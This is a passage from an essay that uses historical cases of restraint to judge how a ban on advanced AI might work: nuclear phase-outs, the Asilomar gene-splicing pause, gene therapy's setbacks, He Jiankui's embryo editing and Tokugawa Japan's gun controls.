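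All four countries had organised opposition to nuclear power, but opponents also needed a way to change government policy. Germany elects its parliament by proportional representation, which let a small anti-nuclear party join a coalition. Italian campaigners could bypass parliament by collecting signatures for a referendum. Opponents of the French programme had no comparable way to do so.

Countries also gave up nuclear power more readily when they depended on it less. Italy got only a few percent of its electricity from it in 1986. The Mechanize founders discount the American decline because coal and gas could replace nuclear power, and evidence from the other countries mostly supports them on this point. In Sweden, a good test case, voters backed an eventual phase-out in 1980, a year after Three Mile Island, but on terms that let the country finish the reactors it was building. Sweden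 went from six reactors to twelve, and the six that remain still supply roughly 30% of its electricity. The chapter on Sweden in Kirchhof, Forstner and colleagues' *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe* calls the 1980 vote "The Referendum that Preserved Nuclear Power".

### Deaths from Germany's closure

Jarvis and colleagues estimated what the closures cost. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about German power plants, demand, fuel prices and weather to predict how much each plant would generate. They then ran the model twice, once with the closures and once with the reactors still running, and attributed the difference to the policy.

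Jarvis and colleagues found that coal plants and net imports had replaced most of the output lost in Germany's nuclear phaseout. In their 2020 working paper, they put the cost at $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The Washington Examiner reported their estimate of the toll under the headline *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. In the published version (2022), they lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, but still concluded that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think that the closures were worth it.

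According to the study, Germany would have burned less coal and exported even more electricity without the closures. National totals don't show this directly. Between 2010 and 2017, the output of coal plants stayed roughly constant, the capacity of wind, solar and other renewable sources more than doubled, and net exports of electricity rose almost tenfold. The claim depends on how much wind and solar power Germany would have built if it had kept its reactors. Deschenes (2022) says in *Out of phase* that the result holds after accounting for faster investment in renewables, but nobody can observe what would have happened. If the closures made the public willing to pay for so many wind farms, the true cost of the closures is lower.

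Other estimates vary widely. The preprint *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* attributes a total of 5,800 deaths to the closures. The pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet arrives at 19,200 by assuming that coal supplied 98% of the replacement power. It seems safe to conclude that the closures caused thousands of deaths, but how many is uncertain.

In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans still supported the policy. Deschenes suggests that they may have lacked information about its costs, and that many remembered the fear after Chernobyl, whereas nobody can trace a particular death from lung disease to a particular coal plant. A ban can therefore stay popular while doing more harm than the accidents it prevents, if the harm is spread thinly enough. The same could happen with a ban on AI if the main harm were that some medicines were never discovered.

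### Who would have gained from more reactors

AI Impacts studied nuclear power as part of its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project defines a resisted temptation as a case in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. Germany fits this definition imperfectly because the voters who demanded the closures feared an accident in their own country and so were protecting themselves.

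AI Impacts estimated the value of the nuclear power that the United States did not build. It put the cost of new nuclear power at $150 per megawatt-hour, including $120 (80%) for construction. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American price, which would cut construction to $30 and the total to $60, somewhat below most estimates for coal and about the same as gas. AI Impacts therefore assumed a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour over coal. If reactors replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, or about 800 million megawatt-hours, the country would save $16 billion a year.

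Cleaner air would be worth more than that. The switch would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year and around $30 billion of climate damage. But if the reactors replaced gas, they would save almost no money and prevent about 2,000 deaths. The comparison with gas is increasingly relevant because coal's share of American electricity fell from 45% to 20% between 2010 and 2022.

These figures suggest why the temptation was easier to resist than it looks. A utility can charge people for electricity, but not for preventing lung disease. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this uncertainty about who could have captured the value the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. The doubt is justified for new American reactors, whose builders could not count on a profit. It is much weaker for Germany, where the government shut down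 working reactors that were making money for their owners.

### Fewer plants, less practice

Refusing to build a technology can also make it worse. Manufacturers usually make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Economists measure this with a learning rate, the percentage by which the cost falls each time total capacity doubles. Lang (2016), in *Nuclear power learning rates*, put the American rate at 23% until about 1970. At that rate, three doublings would cut the cost of a plant by more than half (0.77 × 0.77 × 0.77 ≈ 0.46). After about 1970 he found a rate of minus 94%, so the cost nearly doubled with each doubling of capacity. Germany's rate was minus 82%, and of the countries he studied, only South Korea avoided the reversal.

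AI Impacts explains the change as a vicious circle. Regulation and protest made plants more expensive, so utilities ordered fewer. Engineers then had fewer chances to practise or to try out new designs on a small scale, so plants stayed expensive, which further discouraged orders.

Lack of practice is probably a better explanation of why American costs never came back down than of why they rose. Costs began to climb in the early 1970s, when Americans were building more reactors than ever, so lack of practice can't have been the cause. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* concludes that costs have depended more on each country's policies and institutions than on technological learning. Costs fell through almost all of South Korea's programme and rose only mildly in France.

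Lang (2017), in *Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960's*, argues that without the disruption, nuclear power might now cost a tenth of what it does and could have prevented up to 10 million deaths between 1980 and 2015. This larger claim is also hard to accept, because it assumes that costs would have kept falling at their early pace for decades. The early prices are also an unreliable baseline, because manufacturers sold several of the first large American plants at fixed prices and lost money on them.

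### Countries that changed their minds

On 23 September 2026, Italy's Senate gave final approval, by 81 votes to 51, to a law that prepares for a return to nuclear power. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) stresses that the law does not authorise any plant or specify possible sites. It gives the government twelve months to write the detailed rules. According to myportal.gr's *Η Ιταλία επιστρέφει στην πυρηνική ενέργεια*, the energy minister expects the first small reactors around 2033 or 2034. By then, Italy will have gone more than forty years without a working nuclear plant.

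Italy's government says that new designs have made the 1987 vote obsolete, but it has relied at least as much on the price of energy. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and conflicts in the Middle East made imported fuel look dangerous, and ministers expect data centres to need more electricity. A June poll cited in Reuters' *Italian Parliament backs Meloni's plan to restart nuclear power* found that 51% supported a restart, but most people opposed a plant near their own homes.

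Other countries have moved in the same direction. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed a 2003 law requiring every reactor to close. Taiwan shut its last reactor the same month. In an August referendum, about three quarters of voters supported restarting it, but they fell short of the quarter of the electorate needed for the vote to count. Japan shut all its reactors within about a year of the Fukushima disaster and then restarted some of them. In January 2026 Tepco, which ran the Fukushima plant, started up a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the company's first since the disaster.

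In the United States, AI companies have become some of the nuclear industry's most eager customers. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Its owner had closed the reactor in 2019 because it was losing money, and now planned to restart it. ITIF's *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program* (2025) explains that the White House set a goal the following year of 300 gigawatts of new nuclear capacity by 2050, partly to meet demand from AI. That goal may not be met, since recent American reactors have run very late and far over budget.

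These countries changed course when energy became scarcer or more valuable and the old decision began to cost more than voters or companies would pay. They did not have to show that their earlier fears were mistaken. Germany's reactors remain closed, and their owners have been dismantling them, so reversing the phase-out now would be far more expensive than it would have been in 2011.

### What carries over to AI

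The nuclear bans covered reactors with quite different designs from the one at Chernobyl, which shows that people will sometimes blame a technology as a whole. The refusal can also outlast the politicians who began it. Both facts make the middle steps of the usual story more plausible for AI than the robotaxi cases do.

AI Impacts expects the power of social norms to carry over best from nuclear power to AI. An executive who proposed building a reactor in breach of the safety rules would lose their reputation, and people could come to see unauthorised AI development in the same way. Regulators might also be as cautious about AI as they are about reactors, because the public blames officials for approving something that goes wrong but rarely thanks them for approving something that goes well.

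A ban on AI would be harder to enforce than a ban on nuclear power, because anybody can see a reactor being built, but from outside, a data centre training an AI looks much like one updating a search engine. A country that banned AI could also rely on its neighbours even more easily than Italy did, since people can use a foreign model over the internet, while importing electricity requires a power line.

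Another difference is that companies can charge for AI directly, whereas much of the benefit of nuclear power was cleaner air, which reactor owners could not charge for. Countries that gave up reactors could use coal or imported power instead, but a country that gave up advanced AI might have no substitute as good. A ban on selling AI would not necessarily slow its development the way cancelled orders slowed the reactor builders, because a company can keep improving a model in its own laboratory.

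A partial ban would also achieve less for AI than for nuclear power. Someone worried about radioactive waste can see two reactors as roughly twice as bad as one, so each plant Germany closed counted as progress. If one sufficiently powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, a ban that held in Germany and Italy but not in France would leave most of the danger in place.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* describes a broader kind of restraint in geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate. It values geoengineering at trillions of dollars a year by mid-century, yet scientists and campaigners have largely prevented even small experiments. Scientists work across borders, so their disapproval reached further than any national law. The taboo was also fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew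 more than twentyfold in two years. AI Impacts doubts that a similar taboo could now take hold in AI, where thousands of people have already built careers.

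## Gene experiments: a pause before any accident, and two after failures

Climate scientists kept geoengineering experiments rare largely by disapproving of them, and biologists have similarly tried to restrain parts of their own field. In 1974 they postponed some gene-splicing experiments before any known accident. Gene therapy, which treats disease by putting working genes into a patient's cells, lost many of its backers after a volunteer died in 1999, but the field later recovered. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Most countries with a rule on creating babies this way still prohibit it.

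### Eleven scientists ask for a pause

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different organisms. Bacteria that receive it copy it whenever they divide. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how her teacher Robert Pollack, alarmed that the bacteria might spread a cancer gene among people, insisted that the work stop. Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz gave up the experiment.

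By the summer of 1973 other researchers had used the new methods to make *E. coli* resistant to an antibiotic. Scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in *Science* asking scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Berg and his colleagues admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and might be holding up worthwhile research.

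The signatories had no power to punish anyone, yet everybody observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It probably helped that the request was narrow, few laboratories could do the work, and a conference on resuming it was only months away. It probably also helped that the signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique and were restricting their own work. The technique was also new, and AI Impacts thinks that scientists have the most influence over a technology at this early stage.

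Some Europeans still suspected the Americans' motives. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes a Swiss biologist who had heard a colleague complain that the Americans had taken the first interesting results and were now stopping others from catching up. Anyone who leads a field and calls for a pause can expect the same suspicion.

### Asilomar replaces the pause with safety rules

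In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead under precautions that matched its estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment. At the lowest level, researchers wore laboratory coats and didn't eat at the bench. The next level banned sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth. Moderate-risk work required gloves, safety cabinets and lower air pressure inside the room so that air flowed inwards. The highest level required airlocks, showers and equipment to treat the laboratory's air and waste.

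The scientists also planned to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. They continued to defer a few experiments, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that only one in 100 million would survive outside the lab. The guidelines were binding only on research with NIH money, but Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that other federal agencies adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily. The NIH paid for the vast majority of the work, and a university scientist who broke the guidelines could lose a grant, so scientists had a financial reason to comply as well as professional norms.

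Congress considered going further. One proposal would have halted all the research until somebody had assessed the risks, but none of the bills introduced in 1977 and 1978 reached a vote of either full chamber. Johnson records that several states and local governments did regulate the research, though the National Library of Medicine's account wrongly says that no state or local controls became law. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, stopped the riskier experiments for several months from July 1976.

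### The rules loosen within a few years

The NIH first relaxed its rules substantially in December 1978, when it lowered many of its requirements and suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. In July 1981 it exempted most experiments with a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of all studies. Most of the field was therefore exempt from the rules little more than six years after Asilomar.

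Growing evidence of safety was one reason. European scientists joined DNA from a mouse virus to bacterial DNA and found that none of the combinations was as infectious as the virus's own DNA. But those results came after the 1978 revision, which relied heavily on the judgement of virologists at a workshop in England.

Competition also played a part. At an NIH hearing in December 1977, John Tooze of the European Molecular Biology Organization argued that the American rules were too strict. French authorities had approved an experiment at moderate containment that Americans could do only at the highest level. The *New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing studies that the rules still barred in the United States. Cassata and de Chadarevian show that Tooze's organisation then pressed European governments to relax their own rules in step with the American ones, so that European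 biologists would not be disadvantaged. A high-security laboratory in Heidelberg, built because of the original fears, was soon obsolete.

Businesses had taken an interest even earlier. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the pause, on behalf of Cohen and Boyer. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and several groups raced to copy the gene for insulin. Early in 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi writes that the group discovered the mistake on 4 February and kept working with the results before eventually destroying them. Around this time, an observer in Boyer's laboratory thought it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

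Genentech found a legal way round the same rules, which were strictest about natural DNA because it might contain unknown and dangerous fragments. The company paid chemists to build an artificial insulin gene instead. The norm had held for seven months in 1974, but three years later, with a valuable product in sight, it was already weaker among ambitious young scientists.

### Scientists as judges of their own work

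Critics of Asilomar object that the scientists decided for themselves which dangers mattered. At the opening session David Baltimore, one of the organisers, ruled out discussion of engineering human beings and of military uses. A treaty on biological weapons was about to come into force, and *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that states negotiated it, whereas individual scientists organised Asilomar. The conference's planners had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the research, but left him out.

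*CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that scientists who narrow the questions to the risks they know best also decide which kinds of control society gets to consider. Berg defended the narrow focus in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), writing that other uses were still far off, while the safety of the planned experiments was an immediate question that nobody could avoid. He noted that journalists made up more than 10% of the participants and were free to criticise what they heard. He added that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health.

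Berg's safety record is impressive, but it doesn't address the complaint about who decided. He also unintentionally conceded part of the critics' case when he wrote that the participants had a stake in moving the science forward and in not leaving the rules to others. People in that position can start a pause quickly because they know the work and their colleagues trust them, but they are unlikely to make it permanent. AI companies that pause their own research and set the conditions for resuming it have the same conflict of interest.

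### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy grew out of the same science. By the late 1990s researchers were testing it on people with inherited diseases, including ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, in which the liver can't clear ammonia from the blood. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a mild form that he controlled with drugs and diet. In September 1999 he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania.

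Doctors there injected a modified adenovirus, a relative of viruses that cause colds, into the artery that supplies the liver. The virus carried a working copy of the OTC gene. According to *Adenoviral Vectors for Gene Therapy of Hereditary Diseases*, the trial had six groups of three or four people, and the dose rose from 2 billion virus particles per kilogram of body weight in the first group to 600 billion in the last. Researchers use this design to find the highest dose people can tolerate. The gene reached only about 1% of liver cells.

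Gelsinger received the highest dose. He had a severe immune reaction within a day, his organs failed, and he died four days after the injection. *Gene therapy for urea cycle defects* notes that another participant had the same dose and survived, so the researchers could not have predicted his death from the dose alone. But earlier tests had given them some warning. *CRISPR Gene Therapy* recounts that two rhesus monkeys had developed a similar pattern of fatal liver damage.

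The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, found serious faults in how the university had run the trial. The consent form did not mention the monkeys. Earlier volunteers had suffered side effects that should have made the researchers stop and consult the agency, and Gelsinger's ammonia level was above the trial's limit shortly before his treatment. James Wilson, who directed the university's gene-therapy institute, had also founded a company that stood to profit from its research.

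The FDA halted the institute's human trials in January 2000. The university paid more than $500,000 in 2005 to settle the government's claims, and Wilson accepted limits on his work with human subjects until 2010. When the NIH asked researchers elsewhere about trials using adenoviruses, it learned of 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had reported promptly. Both agencies demanded better monitoring and reporting, but neither tried to end gene therapy.

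### Leukaemia, and a halt of three months

The next failure involved a gene therapy for severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID). Children with SCID are born without a functioning immune system, and an ordinary infection can kill them. Doctors in Paris took blood-forming cells from children with one type of SCID, used a retrovirus to add a working gene, and put the cells back. Most of the children developed working immune systems.

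But doctors can't choose where a retrovirus inserts its genes. In some children the genes landed near *LMO2*, a gene that can cause cancer when it becomes too active. Five young patients in trials of this kind developed leukaemia, and one died.

In January 2003, after the second case, the FDA stopped all trials in the United States that used retroviruses in blood-forming cells, but it did not halt other kinds of gene therapy. *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* reports that the agency's advisers met in February to discuss safeguards for patients with life-threatening diseases, and that the agency eased the halt in April.

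Confidence took much longer to return. Investors and drug companies withdrew, and several firms dropped their programmes. *The deLIVERed promises of gene therapy* says that enthusiasm for using adenoviruses to treat the liver was "greatly diminished" after Gelsinger's death. Overselling and poor results, as well as the deaths and cancers, had damaged confidence. A panel advising the NIH had complained in 1995 that researchers were overselling gene therapy, and few patients had benefited since the first trial in 1990. Disappointing results had driven funders away from AI in much the same way.

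### How gene therapy recovered

Researchers looked for safer ways to deliver genes. Many turned to adeno-associated viruses, which usually provoke a weaker immune reaction than adenoviruses. Wilson's own laboratory discovered some of the most useful ones. Other researchers redesigned the viruses used in blood cells to make them less likely to switch on a cancer gene.

Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012. In 2017, 18 years after Gelsinger died, the FDA approved its first for an inherited disease, a form of blindness. In 2019 it approved one for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that often kills babies. The virus that carries the gene in that treatment came from Wilson's laboratory. In 2023 British and American regulators approved the first medicine based on gene editing, for sickle-cell disease.

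In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia, some of them from the hospital that had treated Gelsinger, gave a baby called KJ Muldoon a gene-editing therapy designed for him alone. He had a disease closely related to Gelsinger's, which was OTC deficiency. People with OTC deficiency have waited longer. *Genetic Therapy Approaches for Ornithine Transcarbamylase Deficiency* (Seker Yilmaz and Gissen, 2023) still listed a liver transplant as the only cure, though donors are scarce and patients need drugs for life to prevent rejection.

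Patient deaths now disrupt the field much less. Two teenagers with muscular dystrophy died of liver failure in 2025 after receiving a gene therapy made by Sarepta. The FDA asked the company to stop all shipments in July, then within two weeks let it resume shipments for patients who could still walk.

### He Jiankui's edited babies

All these treatments change cells in a patient's body, and the patient's children do not inherit the changes. Editing an embryo is different because the child will carry the change in all or nearly all of their cells and can pass it on. CRISPR–Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made such editing practical in the 2010s.

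Biologists at first responded as they had in 1974. In April 2015 a group of prominent scientists and ethicists, including Berg and Baltimore, published a call for a worldwide halt to heritable genetic changes, which *Limits of Responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2015) describes as a moratorium. A larger conference followed. *Trust in Science* traces the same sequence in both episodes, with private discussions, then a letter in a journal, then a meeting.

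In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and tried to disable *CCR5*, the gene for a protein the virus uses to enter cells. Some people naturally inherit a broken version of the gene and resist infection. His edits did not reproduce that version, and one twin appeared to have kept a working copy of the gene, so she probably gained little protection. A third edited child was born the following year.

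The girls had no medical need for the experiment. Clinics can already wash sperm to keep a father from passing on HIV, and He's team did this. The experiment exposed the girls to the risk of unintended changes to their DNA for protection that they could have got by other means.

Several American scientists knew about He's plans, and at least one learned of the pregnancy months before the announcement. Some tried to dissuade him, but nobody spoke out publicly. Bill Joy had foreseen this weakness when he wrote that relinquishment would need scientists willing to report wrongdoing. Baltimore, who had helped run Asilomar, called the affair a failure of self-regulation.

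He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. The court found that his team had forged ethical approval documents. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. Implanting an edited embryo has been a specific crime in China since 2021.

The professional norm had failed to prevent the experiment, but it shaped the response. He Jiankui had apparently expected fame, but no journal published his account of the twins, and scientists across the world condemned him. After leaving prison in 2022, he returned to research and proposed editing embryos to prevent Alzheimer's disease. He has already lost his reputation and so has less to fear from his colleagues, which makes the norm alone unlikely to restrain him now.

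### New moratorium calls and new companies

In March 2019 Berg joined 17 other scientists and ethicists in calling for a global moratorium on creating gene-edited children. They proposed a fixed period, perhaps five years, during which no country would allow it. Afterwards each country could decide for itself, provided it gave notice and held a public debate.

National science academies set up an international commission to work out how human germline editing might eventually be done safely. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2019), in *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing*, called this premature and objected to letting a single commission set the global agenda. They wanted scientists to share the discussion with other scholars and with people from different political and religious backgrounds. Berg had reached a similar conclusion in 2004 about his own model, the Asilomar meeting.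 He thought such a meeting would fail on these questions because the participants would disagree about values as well as risks, and many would have money at stake.

The law is stricter than these disputes suggest. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none expressly allowed it. The United States has no criminal ban, but since 2015 Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the FDA from considering any application to try it. This blocks a legal trial for as long as Congress keeps renewing the provision.

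Private investors began to test these limits in 2025. Preventive, a San Francisco company whose backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI, announced about $30 million for research on embryo editing. It said it would not try to create a child unless the research showed that the method was safe. Two other start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, had similar ambitions. In May that year three organisations representing gene- and cell-therapy researchers and companies had asked for a ten-year international moratorium. They probably wanted to protect their own field as well as the children, since another scandal could frighten patients and investors away from ordinary gene therapy.

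### Why gene therapy recovered and embryo editing did not

Patients wanted gene therapy. Families of children with SCID could compare the risk of leukaemia with the risks of the disease and of a poorly matched bone-marrow transplant. *A Look to Future Directions in Gene Therapy Research for Monogenic Diseases* made this argument in 2006, noting that existing treatments were often inadequate or dangerous themselves. Regulators who banned gene therapy would have had to explain to these families why their children could not have it.

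Embryo editing has few such supporters, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease have a simpler option. A clinic can create several embryos, test them and implant one without the disease. Editing would be useful only to the rare couples who can't produce a healthy embryo, or to parents who want to improve a child who would have been healthy anyway.

The harm also falls on different people. Gelsinger agreed to take part in his trial, though the researchers had not told him everything he needed to know, and the harm ended with him. An embryo can't agree to anything, and its descendants may inherit any mistake. Many people therefore think embryo editing is wrong even when they accept dangerous experiments on adult volunteers.

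Funders and clinics reinforced both outcomes. Doctors could test gene therapies openly in hospitals, with grants and approval from regulators. Anyone who wants to edit a baby needs a fertility clinic willing to implant the embryo, and in most countries the clinic could lose its licence or its staff could go to prison. He Jiankui evaded this control by deceiving people. Private companies, which do not need the NIH's money, might do so by finding a permissive country.

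Of these causes, the lack of demand probably matters most. It makes the prohibition easy to keep, so the prohibition's survival is weak evidence that people can refuse something they badly want. Keeping it would be much harder if a company could reliably offer parents taller or cleverer children. The Mechanize founders make a similar point about human cloning, and it applies better to embryo editing than to nuclear power.

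Like gene therapy, advanced AI already has customers who want it, including some who hope it will find cures. After an accident, they would press governments to fix the fault and carry on, as the families of sick children did. But AI, like embryo editing, can also harm people who never chose it, and that risk is a large part of what made embryo editing unacceptable. A disaster that mainly hurt bystanders would create much stronger support for a ban than one that hurt only paying users.

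## Restraint among rivals: Japanese firearms, atomic energy and biological weapons

Biologists who paused experiments in 1974 risked losing discoveries to others, but a government that gives up a weapon while its enemies keep theirs risks losing a war. If governments come to see advanced AI as a source of military power, a ban would have to survive this harsher competition.

The main danger is cheating. Suppose a government gains G if it breaks an agreement in secret, loses L if the others find out in time to respond, and has a chance p of being discovered. Cheating is worthwhile on average when (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, which means p is less than G ÷ (G + L). If the gain is three times the loss, cheating is worthwhile when the chance of discovery is below 75%. Nobody can measure these quantities for a real treaty, and this calculation leaves out fear, since a government that does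 not want to cheat may do so because it expects its rival to. But it helps explain why weak inspection can be good enough for one weapon and useless for another.

### Perrin's account of Japan

People who think rivals can give up a weapon often cite Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1867. Maas's list describes a 250-year ban on firearms there. The story comes mainly from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. While serving in the Korean War, Perrin learned that a Japanese army carrying guns had reached the Chinese border centuries earlier.

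Portuguese travellers brought two matchlocks, guns fired with a burning cord, to Japan in 1543. The country was fighting a long civil war, and its smiths were soon making excellent copies. *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), a review of Perrin's book, repeats his figures of 10,000 gunners on one side of a battle in 1575 and 40,000 in the invasion of Korea twenty years later. Perrin believed that Japan probably had more and better guns than any European country, though its cannon were inferior. By his account, the Japanese began to give up guns in 1603 and went back to swords, spears and bows until an American fleet arrived in 1853.

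Perrin's main explanation was that the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, hated a weapon that let a quickly trained peasant kill a man who had practised swordsmanship all his life. The government therefore took control of gunmaking and permitted very little of it. An essay published by the Nippon Foundation lists three other reasons he gave: the Japanese wanted to restore a code of ethics that guns had damaged, foreigners already thought the country too strong to invade, and the Japanese despised Western culture, which they associated with guns, Christianity and commerce. According to the essay, there is some truth in each reason, but a nation is unlikely to settle its defence on grounds of ethics or taste.

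Perrin hoped the case would encourage people trying to control nuclear weapons. The historian Watt was not convinced, because Japan at the time was a closed feudal country in a long peace.

### Villages with hundreds of guns

Historians of Japan have a more basic objection, that the Japanese never gave up the gun. Enomoto (2018) reuses Perrin's title, *Giving Up the Gun*, with a question mark and explains that Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s, while English-language writers on gun control have kept repeating it.

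Local records are hard to reconcile with Perrin's claim that the country became almost free of guns. In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain, the territory of one lord, owned more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had only 200. In the mountain villages of Shiiba, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836. Farmers used them to hunt and to keep boar and deer off the crops. After the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his area, but his successor gave them back in 1639.

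The shoguns did restrict the supply of guns. According to *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026), they forbade the gunsmiths of Nagahama, one of the main centres of gunmaking, to travel to other provinces, share their methods or sell a gun without reporting it. In return, the smiths received a stipend whether or not they made anything. At Sakai, near Osaka, output fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to at most about 500 a year by 1700. But old guns lasted a long time, and Galindo García cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 in circulation during the period.

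A farmer needed a licence for a gun, and the village decided who could be trusted with one. Enomoto mentions a man who asked to keep his gun for another year and lost it because his neighbours judged him selfish. Many guns were unlicensed. When officials surveyed the domain of Kishū, they recorded about 7,000 guns for hunting and crop protection and confiscated another 8,013.

Some lords also broke the rules. According to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a text for visitors published by MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, the lord of Sendai covertly sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking and then set up a secret works that ran until the nineteenth century. Tokugawa Japan is therefore an example of imperfectly enforced arms control rather than a ban.

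### Peace came first

Perrin's account also overstates the role of taste, since the samurai did not despise guns. Galindo García counts 72 scrolls on marksmanship from eight schools between 1608 and 1621 alone, and one shogun made a ceremonial salvo part of the New Year celebrations. Guns disappeared from battle mainly because the wars ended. The Tokugawa defeated their last serious opponents in 1615, and after the Amakusa uprising Japan had no major civil conflict for more than two centuries.

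The shoguns worked hard to keep it that way. Lords had to travel regularly to the capital, Edo (now Tokyo), with an expensive retinue, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. Guards on the main roads searched for guns going into Edo and hostages coming out. A lord who secretly made guns could probably get away with it, as Sendai's did, because the government often settled for outward obedience. But he gained little unless he meant to start a war against the shogun and every loyal lord while the shogun held his family, so poor detection did not matter much.

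Enomoto finds a more interesting kind of restraint between lords and villagers, who both had guns but rarely shot at each other. Protesting villagers fired guns as signals, and lords generally kept theirs out of the confrontation. A lord who shot villagers could lose their acceptance of his rule, and by the mid-eighteenth century the central government generally prohibited lords from shooting villagers who hadn't used guns first. Under a law of 1610, the authorities could kill everybody in a village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water. This tacit agreement depended on both sides expecting to go on living together, and it didn't require either to disarm.

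None of these arrangements bound foreigners. From the 1630s the shoguns restricted foreign trade and contact, and for two centuries no outside power seriously threatened to invade. European and American weapons improved during this time, but *Guns for the Samurai* (Romanchev, 2024) says Japanese armies used much the same matchlock from the 1540s to the 1860s. The Japanese knew about flintlocks, which ignite the powder with a spark instead of a burning cord. Samurai preferred matchlocks not out of restraint but because they thought the blow of the flint disturbed the aim and made flintlocks less accurate.

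The first serious attempt to catch up came during Britain's 1839–42 war with China. Takashima Shūhan, a wealthy official in Nagasaki, bought Dutch muskets and cannon, trained about 300 men and demonstrated them near Edo in 1841. The government bought his weapons but arrested him the following year for acting without authority. After the American fleet arrived in 1853, the government pardoned him and made him its chief military instructor.

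By then the gap was wide. Romanchev reports a test in which shooters fired 200 rounds from each of two weapons at a target 400 yards away. They hit it 9 times with a smoothbore musket and 105 times with a new type of rifle. Between 1863 and 1869 Japan imported 517,000 to 607,000 guns, at least two and a half times its estimated stock of old matchlocks. The Japanese used them mostly in the civil war that ended the shogunate. The old controls had lasted while one government could manage all the rivals who mattered, and they collapsed within about fifteen years of the arrival of rivals it could not control.

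### The plan to put atomic energy under one authority

In 1946 no government had authority over both the United States and the Soviet Union. The physicists who first tried to keep the atomic bomb from spreading had already found how difficult the lack of such an authority made their task. In 1939 Leo Szilard, who had foreseen the bomb, asked colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. American journals later stopped publishing it. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that the papers had stopped, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in 1942 urging him to do the same.

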